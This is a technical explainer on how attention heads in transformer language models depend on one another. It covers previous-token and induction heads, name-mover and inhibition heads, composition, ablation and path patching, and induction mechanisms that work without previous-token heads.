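# Do attention heads come in bundles? How induction heads depend on previous-token heads, and name movers on inhibition heads

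## How attention heads pass information to each other

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that move information from one word of a text to another. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers have studied more closely than most models, has 144 of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, have found that certain heads do recognisable jobs, and that some can do their jobs only by using the output of a head in an earlier layer. The best-known pair is the induction head, which continues a phrase that has appeared before, and the previous-token head, which usually supplies the information the induction head uses. A longer chain of heads ends in the name-mover heads, which copy a person's name into the model's answer.

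If these partnerships were reliable, anyone who found one kind of head in an unfamiliar model could expect to find its partners too. Whether they are reliable is partly a question of what it means for one head to "depend" on another, and defining that properly requires a few technical concepts.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

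*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every attention head and MLP computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Heads can pass information to each other only through this stream. An earlier head adds a vector to it, and a later head may or may not pick up that vector, depending on its weights.

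Attention heads often don't pass information to each other. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and each head works in only 64 of them, so a later head can easily read from directions that an earlier head doesn't write to. The earlier head's output then has no effect on the later one. A head can use only what earlier layers have written, not the output of other heads in its own layer. In GPT-style models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

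### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head has two separable parts. Two of its weight matrices, here Q and K, determine which positions it attends to. Two others, V and O, determine what it copies from them. Take a current position i and an earlier position j, with residual-stream vectors xᵢ and xⱼ. Leaving aside some rescaling, the attention score is

score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)

The vector Q xᵢ is the query, which roughly describes what the head should attend to from position i. The vector K xⱼ is the key, which describes position j for comparison with the query. Their dot product is the score for position j, and it is large when the two vectors align. The softmax function turns the scores for all available positions into attention weights that add up to one. The head then multiplies each position's value, V xⱼ, by its weight and sums the results, and the matrix O maps this sum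 into the residual stream at position i.

Now suppose that an earlier head has added a vector e to the stream. Each x is then r + e, where r stands for everything else in it, and the score splits into four terms:

score(i, j) = (Q rᵢ) · (K rⱼ) + (Q rᵢ) · (K eⱼ) + (Q eᵢ) · (K rⱼ) + (Q eᵢ) · (K eⱼ)

The first term does not depend on the earlier head. In the second, the earlier head's output at position j is part of the key and changes which queries position j matches, which is called key composition. In the third, the earlier head's output at position i is part of the query and changes which keys the later head's query matches, which is called query composition. The last term combines key and query composition. Value composition does not appear in the score. It happens when the later head attends to position j and copies the earlier head's output along with everything else at that position,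 which adds O V eⱼ, times the attention weight, to position i.

Elhage and colleagues stress that value composition differs in kind from key and query composition. If one head moves information from a first position to a second, and a later head moves it on to a third, the combined effect is still to move information, so the two behave like a single "virtual" head. Key and query composition change where the later head attends, an effect that no single head can reproduce by moving information.

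Five types of head matter for what follows:

- A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward.
- A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token.
- An induction head, on meeting A again after an earlier "A B", attends to B and raises its probability as the next token.
- A name-mover head attends from the end of a sentence to a name and copies that name to the output.
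- An inhibition head steers name movers away from a name that has occurred twice.

The last two come from work on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) illustrates each kind of composition with one pair of heads. Previous-token heads act on the keys of induction heads, inhibition heads on the queries of name movers, and duplicate-token heads on the values of inhibition heads.

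### How a head gets its label

Researchers usually classify a head by its attention pattern on artificial text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence followed by a copy. A head's previous-token score is the average attention it pays from each position to the one before. Its duplicate-token score is the average attention from a token in the copy to the same token in the original, 100 places back. Its induction score is the average attention from a token in the copy to the token that followed it in the original, 99 places back. Because the tokens are random, none is more likely than another to follow a given token, so ordinary word statistics don't affect the scores.

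For induction heads, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) adds a requirement about output. On repeated random text, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must also raise that token's logit. This definition is based on behaviour and doesn't mention previous-token heads, so a head can qualify however it gets the information it uses.

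Raw attention averages are hard to compare across text lengths, and selectivity is an attempt to fix that. The formula, as Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, prints it, is

selectivity = attention to the target positions ÷ [1 / (T − k)]

where T is the number of tokens in the context and k the number of target positions. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 1. But the reported values cannot come from this denominator. Xu's test sequences have 256 tokens, so a head with all its attention on a single target could reach 255 at most, and yet the strongest previous-token head in Pythia 1B, an open model from EleutherAI, scores 98 million. The denominator in use seems to be the attention that the head actually pays to other positions. A worked example in the same paper divides by exactly that, and Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, remarks that baseline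 values can become too small for 16-bit arithmetic to represent.

The discrepancy matters less at the thresholds Xu uses than at very high scores. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50, and as part of the previous-token circuit if it is at least 100. In a 256-token sequence, a score of 50 means the head puts about 20% of its attention on the target under the printed formula, or about 16% if the denominator is the average over the other 255 positions. At very high scores, that average is close to zero, so tiny differences in leftover attention separate a score of ten thousand from one of ten million.

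A head labeled for one function can also perform others. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In the three models of about one billion active parameters that Xu examined, between 54% and 78% of all heads attended mainly to the first token. Sorting heads by their single highest score therefore hides other useful work that some of them do. One head in Pythia 410M scored 287 for attention to the first token and 124 for induction, and removing it alone halved the model's performance on induction.

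### How to test a connection

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not whether later parts of the model use the result. This has also proved difficult to determine from the weights. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score, which multiplies the earlier head's output matrix by the later head's input matrix and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors. In GPT-2 small, however, Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Splitting each matrix into its simplest components made the known pairs stand out for query and value composition, but not for key composition. Most of the evidence therefore comes from intervening on a running model.

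The crudest intervention is ablation, removing a head's contribution and measuring the effect on the model's output. In IOI, the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. A researcher can set the head's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name appears, while keeping what they share, such as the presence of a name. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) also describes a third option, resampling, which replaces the output with one the model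 computed on another randomly chosen text.

Ablation can understate a head's role because other heads compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers of GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, since backup heads took over the copying. Ablation can also overstate a head's role, because removing almost any handful of heads from a sensitive layer does damage. To account for this, experimenters use a matched-random control. They ablate the same number of randomly chosen other heads in the same layers and compare the two losses.

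One random draw is not enough, however. Pythia 1B gets 4.05% of the answers right on the synthetic induction test in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026). Ablating one random set of heads raised that to 36%, while eight further draws averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%. The paper's later experiments use ten draws for each control. In OLMo 1B, another open model, ablating the five strongest candidates for inhibition heads lowered accuracy on IOI by 32 percentage points, against an average of 6.6 points for the random sets, with a standard deviation of 9.3. That gap is convincing, but in the lowest layers the random sets sometimes do so much damage, and vary so widely, that the comparison is largely inconclusive.

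Even a well-controlled ablation cuts everything that a head sends to every later component. To test a single connection, Wang and colleagues devised path patching. They run the model on an IOI sentence and on a variant with three unrelated names, and store the output of every head. Next they run the original sentence again with the sending head's output taken from the variant and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, and they record the query, key or value that the receiving head would now compute. In a final run on the original sentence they insert only this recorded input and let everything after it proceed normally. If the logit difference drops, the drop came through that connection. (The path may run through MLPs on the way, but not through other heads.)

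Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to whole sets of connections. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that are supposed to matter. To test it, they feed a different text into all the other paths and measure how much the model's output changes. The hypothesis explains 100% of the behaviour if the output does not change on any example, and 0% if it changes as much as it would with no path treated as important. If the output changes even more than that, the score is negative.

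### Three meanings of "A depends on B"

The sentence "induction heads depend on previous-token heads" can make three quite different claims.

One head can depend on another for information. To attend to B because A came before it, a head needs an attention score that reflects the token before B. But it computes that score from only two vectors, the one at the current position and the one at B's. Olsson and colleagues point out that, in a standard model, an earlier head must therefore have already added the missing information to one of these vectors. Usually the information is added at B's position and enters the key. Elhage and colleagues describe a second method for models whose residual stream contains position information. In these models, an earlier head can copy the location of the earlier A to the current position, where it enters the query. The need for an earlier head follows from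 how attention scores are computed, so it holds whichever head writes the information.

Another claim is that, in a given model, a specific previous-token head provides the information that a specific induction head uses. Researchers test such claims one model at a time, using ablation and path patching.

The remaining claim is about co-occurrence, that models containing induction heads also contain previous-token heads. Only a survey of many models can establish it.

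An induction head needs information about the preceding token, but that information doesn't have to come from a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer design so that each key blended in the key of the position before, which gives every head this information directly. One-layer models have no earlier layer in which a previous-token head could sit, and they normally gain little from longer contexts. With the altered keys, they did gain from longer contexts.

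A supply relation found in one model also does not necessarily hold in another. Xu ablated the previous-token heads of three models of similar size and measured accuracy on IOI. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B, but the same kind of ablation raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B and by 26 in OLMoE, a relative of OLMo that routes each token through a few of its many subnetworks. All three models have eight or nine previous-token heads by Xu's threshold, yet the task depends on those heads only in Pythia, so finding two types of head in the same model doesn't prove that one supplies the other.

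## How a previous-token head makes an induction head possible

In the six-token text C A B D E A, B followed A the first time, so a model that continues the pattern predicts B. An induction head makes this prediction by attending from the last A to the B at position 3. To find that position, it needs information about which token precedes each candidate.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies this information. At every position, it attends one step back and adds a copy of the token there to the residual stream, to mark which token came before. Position 2 gets the mark C, position 3 gets A, position 4 gets B, and so on. In a later layer, the induction head at position 6 builds its query from its own token, A, and compares it with the marks. Only position 3 has the mark A, so the head attends there and copies that position's token, B, which raises B's logit.

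Olsson and colleagues point out that the attended token, B, does not affect where an induction head attends, only what the head copies to its output. The mechanism therefore also works on random tokens that never followed each other in training.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the mechanism into five operations. The earlier head must attend to the previous token and copy it forward. The later head must read its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream, match the query with the key, and copy the value to the output. The reading step is easy to overlook because each head can look perfect by itself even when the later one doesn't read from the directions the earlier one writes to. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, propose that in pretrained language models a shared subspace solves this problem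 by aligning early layers with later ones.

### The attention in numbers

Suppose that each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for its own letter and 0 everywhere else. Each position keeps its token in one block of the residual stream, and the previous-token head writes its mark in another. The induction head's score for a position is 8 times the dot product of the current token and the mark at that position. A full match therefore scores 8 and a mismatch scores 0. (The 8 is an arbitrary choice.)

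With a perfect previous-token head, position 3 scores 8 and the other five positions score 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

attention to B = e⁸ / (e⁸ + 5e⁰) = 2981 / 2986 ≈ 99.8%

Now suppose that the previous-token head is blurred, with 60% of its attention on the previous token and 40% on the current one. The mark at position 3 is then 0.6 A plus 0.4 B, and its score drops to 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. Meanwhile, the two As have 0.4 A in their own marks and score 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 each:

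attention to B = e⁴·⁸ / (e⁴·⁸ + 2e³·² + 3e⁰) = 121.5 / (121.5 + 49.1 + 3) ≈ 70%

Without a previous-token head there are no marks, every position scores 0, and B does no better than any other token:

attention to B = e⁰ / 6e⁰ = 1/6 ≈ 16.7%

| Position | Token | Attention, perfect head | Attention, 60/40 head | Attention, no head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.03% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| 2 | A | 0.03% | 14.1% | 16.7% |
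| 3 | B | 99.8% | 70.0% | 16.7% |
| 4 | D | 0.03% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| 5 | E | 0.03% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| 6 | A | 0.03% | 14.1% | 16.7% |

A stronger match can make up for a blurred previous-token head. If a full match scores 20 instead of 8, B gets about 96% of the induction head's attention even with the 60/40 head. But if the previous-token head splits its attention evenly between the previous token and the current one, B and both As tie at any match score, and none can get more than a third, at least if the induction head reads only the marks.

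Longer texts need stronger matches, because every irrelevant position takes a small share of the attention. With a perfect previous-token head and a match score of 8, B's share falls to about 75% in a text of 1,000 tokens. Raising it back to 99.8% requires a score of about 13.3. The required score grows slowly, with the logarithm of the text's length, so one pair of heads can handle long contexts.

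If A has occurred several times, every token that followed it has a matching mark. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, uses the example A C A B D A C D C A, where C has followed A twice and B once. The simple mechanism above gives each of these three positions a third of the attention, so C, the most frequent continuation, gets two thirds. To copy the most recent continuation instead, which in this text is also C, the head must also give more attention to later positions.

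### The matching term

The same calculation works for any text and any pair of heads. Write tᵢ for the one-hot vector of the token at position i, and a(j, m) for the attention that the previous-token head pays from position j to position m. The part of the induction head's score that comes from the marks is

score(i, j) = tᵢ · W (Σₘ a(j, m) tₘ)

The sum in brackets is the mark at position j, a mixture of the tokens to which the previous-token head attended from there. If that head is perfect, the expression reduces to tᵢ · W tⱼ₋₁, a comparison of the current token with the token before position j. Elhage and colleagues write this key-composition term compactly as

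Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W

Id describes how information moves between positions on its way to the query. It is the identity, so the information doesn't move, and the induction head's query at position i comes from the token at position i. A_prev describes the movement on the way to the key. It is the previous-token head's attention pattern, a grid of weights in which each position puts most of its weight on the position before it. W gives a score to every pair of a query-side token and a key-side token. In the worked example, W is 8 times the identity matrix, so each token matches only itself.

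In a trained model, no single component contains W. It is a product of matrices from both heads:

W = Eᵀ Qᵀ K O V E

E turns tokens into their starting vectors, O and V belong to the previous-token head, and Q and K belong to the induction head. The ability to match a token with an earlier copy of itself therefore depends on both heads.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, W has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of W is a weighted mix of tokens that W only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, the mix scores positively against itself, as matching requires. Random matrices tend to have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a W with almost only positive eigenvalues is strong evidence of matching, but it doesn't prove that every token matches itself. For example,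 the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first of its two tokens scores −1 against itself.

Olsson and colleagues report that this term drove the attention of all the induction heads in the small, attention-only models that the team analyzed. The induction heads' value and output matrices also had positive eigenvalues, which indicates that the heads copy the attended token to the output. The team could not carry out the same analysis on models with MLPs, so for ordinary language models the claim has to rest on experiments instead of analysis of the weights.

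Even in a small model, the heads did not match the formula exactly. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, the previous-token head also attended somewhat to the current token and the token two places back. After they fixed a bug in their measure of composition, the previous-token head remained just as important, but two of the induction heads turned out to read also from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

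Attending further back can be useful because an induction head may have to match more than one token. If a text contains both "X A B" and "Y A C", matching A alone isn't enough to choose between B and C. To match X as well, the induction head needs the token before the current A in its query, and the token two places before B in B's key. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match any number of preceding tokens.

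### The same mechanism in hand-built and trained weights

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) wrote out weights for both heads. Their previous-token head matches each position's vector with the vector for the position before, regardless of the tokens there. It then copies the previous token's embedding, multiplied by the head's value and output matrices.

The alteration solves a problem that the worked example avoided by giving marks a block of their own. In a real residual stream, tokens and marks add up in the same vector. If the previous-token head copied A unchanged, position 3 would contain B + A and position 2 would contain A + C. The induction head could not distinguish "this token is A" from "the token before this one was A", and its attention would split three ways, just as it does with an evenly blurred head. Multiplying by a random matrix turns A's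 vector into a new one that is almost perpendicular to all the originals. In 128 dimensions, the usual size in these experiments, two unrelated vectors of length one typically have a dot product of about 0.09, close enough to zero to keep tokens and marks apart. The induction head's matching matrix then pairs each token's original vector with its altered version:

K = Σₖ w(k) (O V w(k))ᵀ

Here w(k) is the vector for token k, O and V again belong to the previous-token head, and the sum runs over all the tokens that the head should be able to match. (The query matrix is the identity in this construction, so K does all the matching.)

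Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on generated texts with the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that each of a few "trigger" characters had one fixed successor within a text, which changed from text to text, so a model has to find the successor in the text itself. After the successor had appeared once, two-layer transformers with one head per layer predicted it with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every text and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. With fixed triggers, the induction head worked only for the characters that had served as triggers in training. A matching matrix can therefore cover only part of the vocabulary, and a test on other tokens would miss the head.

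Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, read the mechanism directly from trained weights. Their two-layer model, also with one head per layer, learned to give the label of an item after seeing a list of item–label pairs. The model had only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so they could display the score for every possible pairing. In the first layer, the large scores linked each position to the one before. In the second, they linked each token to the copy of itself that the first head had written. The trained weights implemented essentially the same solution that Bietti and colleagues had written by hand.

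*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are sufficient for basic induction. In its construction, the earlier head uses only relative positions and the later head uses only content.

### Why one layer is not enough

Muşat and colleagues note that two layers are needed because B and the last A start out with no information in common. In the text C A B D E A, the right continuation is B. Swapping the first A with D gives C D B A E A, where the right continuation is E. But from the last A, a first-layer head gives B the same score in both texts, because B has neither changed nor moved, and the same is true of E. No choice of weights can therefore make the head score B above E in the first text and E above B in the second.

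This rules out an induction head in the first layer, but the heads in a layer can do more together than one head can alone. One head could find the earlier A and copy its location to the last position. Other heads could copy a record of the entire text there, and a final step could look up the token after that location. However, this brute-force method requires the heads to squeeze the entire text into one position.

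Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that every one-layer solution has a cost of this kind. Their task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads, an embedding dimension of m and p bits of numerical precision, and solves this task for texts of length n over an alphabet of three symbols. Then

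h × m × p = Ω(n)

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and a precision that grows with log n, provided that the alphabet has no more than n symbols. The gap is exponential. The theorem also gives the one-layer model a good deal of freedom. Its queries, keys and values can be any functions of token and position, and any function at all can decode the result, so even an enormous MLP after the attention layer would not help.

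The proof uses a problem in which Alice has k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k and wants to know the bit in that position. Alice sends him a single message without knowing his number. The message must be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings of bits would lead to the same message, and Bob would get the wrong answer for one of them at some position where they differ.

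A one-layer transformer that solves the induction task would give them a way to do it. Together they write a text of length n = 2k + 1. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 in his other odd positions, and the text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is

0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token after the earlier question mark is 0, Alice's second bit, so the transformer's output at the last position is the bit Bob wants to know. There is only one earlier question mark, so the answer is the same whether the task asks for the most recent continuation or the most frequent one.

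Bob can run the transformer himself with very little help. At the last position, a head's output is a weighted average over all the tokens, and the query is the same for every text because the last token is always a question mark. So for each head, Alice can work out the weighted average of the values at her own positions and the total weight of those positions. She sends Bob the m numbers of the average and the logarithm of the total. Bob combines them with his own tokens and gets the head's output. Sanford and colleagues show that rounding each number to 3p bits keeps the error small enough, so Alice sends at most C × h × m × p bits in all, where C is a constant. Because she cannot manage with fewer than k,

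C × h × m × p ≥ k = (n − 1) / 2

This scheme fails at Alice's calculation when the model has two layers. In a one-layer model, the keys and values at her positions depend only on her own bits. Once a previous-token head has run, each of her positions also contains the token to its left, which is Bob's, so she can't compute her share of the attention without knowing where he put the question mark.

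### How far the proof reaches

The theorem as stated doesn't rule out induction by a single layer in models of ordinary size. The small models of Olsson and colleagues, for example, had 12 heads per layer, an embedding dimension of 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, the product h × m × p is about 147,000, while Alice has only about 4,100 bits to send. Yet Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models. The better explanation for this is that no first-layer head can compute the right attention pattern, and that training apparently didn't find a brute-force substitute.

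The proof also depends on the limit on precision. Kozachinskiy explains in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) that an attention layer with unlimited precision can pack its whole input into the digits of its output, and a large enough MLP can then compute anything from it. Kozachinskiy obtained bounds that hold at any precision by limiting the size of the MLP instead, but for two other tasks: looking up an entry in a list and using it to look up another, and finding two numbers that add up to zero. Bounds for low precision don't automatically hold at unlimited precision. For example, recognising palindromes requires a large embedding dimension at low precision but only a constant one at unlimited precision. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) adds that results like that of Sanford and colleagues trade heads against dimension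 and precision, so they don't show that a given number of heads must fail however large the other two are.

The argument shows that information about the earlier A must reach either B's key or the current query, but it doesn't show that a dedicated previous-token head must put it there. Alice's calculation fails if her positions contain any information about their neighbours, and a head that averages over the last few tokens would provide that. Several heads can also supply the information. The model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* had three previous-token heads, each of which could by itself bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

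## Ways to build an induction head without a previous-token head

To predict B, an induction head has to find the position right after an earlier A, so every induction mechanism includes a shift by one position. In the standard mechanism, the previous-token head's attention pattern provides the shift. Other mechanisms produce it elsewhere, so studying them can show whether induction requires a previous-token head or only the information that such a head usually carries.

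### Passing a position through the query

With query composition, the induction head receives a location instead of a token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. In the text C A B D E A, a duplicate-token head in an earlier layer compares the A at position 6 with the tokens before it. It attends to the A at position 2 and copies that token's position vector to position 6. In a later layer, the induction head builds its query from the copied vector and compares the query with the position vectors of all the tokens it can attend to. Its weights pair each position with the next one, so position 3 is the best match, and the head copies the B there to the output.

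A previous-token head matches on position and passes on a token, which the induction head then uses for matching. A duplicate-token head instead matches on a token and passes on a position, so the circuit doesn't have to mark B with the token before it.

Write pₘ for the position vector of position m, and d(i, m) for the attention that the duplicate-token head pays from position i to position m. The relevant part of the induction head's score is then

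score(i, j) = (Σₘ d(i, m) pₘ) · S pⱼ

S combines the duplicate-token head's value and output matrices with the induction head's query and key matrices. If the duplicate-token head attends only to position m, the score should peak at j = m + 1, so S has to turn each position vector into something close to the previous position's vector.

A single matrix can do this at every position if the position vectors follow a regular pattern. Suppose that two of the entries in pₘ are cos(θm) and sin(θm). Moving back one place is then a rotation by the angle θ, wherever it starts, and these two entries contribute

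cos(θ(j − m − 1))

to the score, which is largest at j = m + 1. One pair of entries is not enough. If θ is 1 radian, the positions on either side of the target still score 0.54, and the pattern repeats about every 6.3 positions. If θ is 0.01, the pattern repeats only every 628 positions, but the neighbours score 0.99995 and are almost impossible to tell from the target. A head therefore needs several pairs, some fast enough to separate neighbours and others slow enough to separate distant parts of the text.

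GPT-2 small suits this mechanism. It has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each position in its context. Along their three main directions, these vectors form a helix, so moving forward one position is roughly the same operation everywhere. The model adds the vectors to the residual stream at the start, where any head can copy them.

Many newer models add no position vector to the residual stream. Mistral-7B and Llama 3, for example, use rotary encoding, in which each head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The illustrated walkthrough *Induction heads* points out that a duplicate-token head then has no position vector to copy. Transformers seem able to work out positions for themselves, so an induction head could in theory use those instead, but the walkthrough reports no known evidence that any does. Xu did find, however, that induction in OLMoE needs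 a duplicate-token head. The walkthrough adds that even when position vectors are available, query composition seems to form less easily than key composition, because the heads have to do arithmetic on positions.

Query composition also works less well when A has occurred several times, because the duplicate-token head has to divide its attention among the earlier As and so copies an average of their position vectors. With three earlier As, each match gets only about a third of the full match score, assuming that the position vectors are roughly perpendicular. Under key composition, every position that follows an A has its own mark and gets the full score. In a text of 1,000 tokens with a match score of 8, the three continuations would together receive about 90% of the induction head's attention under key composition and about 4% under query composition. Tripling the match score would make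 up the difference. The duplicate-token head also has to avoid attending to the current A, which matches itself perfectly.

There is little evidence that GPT-2 small uses query composition for induction. The model has the parts for it, since the LessWrong post *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three first-layer heads that attend mostly to tokens identical to the current one. But that doesn't establish that any induction head reads positions from these heads.

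Ji-An and colleagues studied the question using a model of human memory called contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR). When people recall a word from a list, the next word they recall tends to be one that came soon after it. In CMR, this happens because recalling a word brings back the context in which it occurred, and that context brings back the words that followed. CMR's equations have much the same structure as query composition, with the context acting as the position vector.

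The team then fitted CMR to the attention of real heads within five positions of the earlier copy of the current token. Across 12 models, the average error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. This result only describes attention, and a head that works by key composition can attend to exactly the same positions. The 12 models also included Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, whose rotary encoding rules out the direct form of query composition, so a good fit can't be evidence for that form.

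In most of the models the team tested, including GPT-2, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR damaged in-context learning more than removing the same number of random heads. These ablations are causal evidence that the heads matter, but they don't show where the heads get their input. A test of query composition has to change only an induction head's query, as the path-patching experiments on GPT-2 small in the next section do.

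### Mixing neighbouring keys

The altered transformers of Olsson and colleagues, which gave one-layer models the benefit of longer contexts, replace each key with a "smeared" one:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j and kⱼ₋₁ is the key at the position before. Each head learns its own α, which the function σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head is an ordinary one, and when it is 0, the head uses only the previous position's key.

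The formula changes the keys but not the values, so one head can perform induction by itself. In C A B D E A, a head with σ(α) = 0 has A's key at position 3. The last A matches that key, and the head copies the value at position 3, which still comes from B. If σ(α) is 0.4, the key at position 3 is 60% A and 40% B. The blurred previous-token head in the earlier worked example wrote the same mixture, so B again gets about 70% of the attention. At 0.5, B gets the same attention as each A. Training therefore has to push α below zero before the head can favour B.

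Smeared keys also get around the argument that no first-layer head can compute the induction pattern. That argument relies on B's score staying the same when the first A is swapped with D, but with smeared keys, the swap changes the key at B's position.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this advantage jumps from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Ordinary one-layer models never make this jump. With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

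Because the experiment changed the architecture directly, it is causal evidence that easy access to the preceding token affects in-context learning. The earlier timing in deeper models also suggests that they normally have to learn a step during training that smeared keys already provide. Olsson and colleagues are more cautious about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute. The experiment measured in-context learning as a whole and didn't trace the circuit behind it.

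### A shift built into the architecture

Mamba is a family of language models without attention heads. Each layer instead keeps a fixed-size "state" that it updates and reads from at every token. Before a token's vector enters the state, a short convolution mixes it with the vectors at the three previous positions, using separate learned weights for each distance. This is mathematically equivalent to a few attention heads with fixed patterns, one attending to the current position, one to the previous position, and so on. Every Mamba layer therefore starts out with something like a previous-token head, and training only has to determine what it copies.

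Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced induction through a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. They used path patching on texts of the form A B … A, replacing parts of the computation with values from a text that had a different token in B's place. They worked backwards from the prediction:

- They replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect on B's logit, layer 20 had a weaker one, and the other layers hardly mattered.
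- They replaced what entered layer 17's state at each position. Only the position immediately after B had a large effect.
- They replaced the inputs to the convolution at that position. Changing either A or B there had a large effect on the prediction.

In this model, the convolution combines A and B and writes the pair into the state. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from the state. The team intervened at each step, so the evidence is causal, although it comes from one small model. The computation uses no attention heads but still depends on joining each token to the one before it.

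The pair enters the state one position later than necessary. In C A B D E A, the convolution could combine A and B at B's position, but this happens only at D. Wang, Ge and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" motif and don't know what purpose it serves.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found the same delay in a larger model (370 million parameters, 48 layers) and on another task, a version of IOI with three names. One example introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren and then breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", so the answer is "Lucas". Layer 39 was a bottleneck for this task, and its state seemed to store each name one position late. Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution had moved the names.

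To find out which, the researchers separately replaced each part of the convolution with values from a sentence containing a different name. Only the part that reads from one position back mattered, and it mattered at the position after the name, so the shift happens in layer 39 itself. The researchers also edited what entered the state at the position after a name, subtracting the average vector for that name and adding the average for another. This produced the intended answer more than 95% of the time.

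These interventions are also causal, but they concern how names are stored, not induction. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso can't explain the delay either. They noticed that the part of the convolution that reads from three positions back is always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code. The remaining range would still be just enough for the smaller model's induction mechanism, which needs the tokens one and two positions back.

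### When one preceding token is not enough

A single previous-token head can also provide too little information. If a text contains both "X A B" and "Y A C", for example, the induction head has to match X as well as A.

An induction head can instead rely on an earlier head that attends to several tokens at once. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a two-layer, attention-only model in which an induction head works with an "averaging" head that stores a kind of average of the previous four or five tokens. Together they can continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens. But a plain average of tokens loses their order, so by itself it could not distinguish "X A" from "A X".

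Another solution is a chain of heads that each attend one step back. In "X A B", one head copies X to A's position. A second head, in a later layer, attends from B to A and can copy both A and the X stored there. Each further head extends the reach by one token. The same heads also act at the current position, so they can supply this longer history to the induction head's query as well as its keys.

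In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested how pretrained models handle such cases. They arranged eight random tokens in four orders and repeated each arrangement eight times, shuffling the sequence of arrangements. The same token can have a different successor in each arrangement, so attending to all its earlier successors isn't enough to predict the next one. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, still learned to predict the texts.

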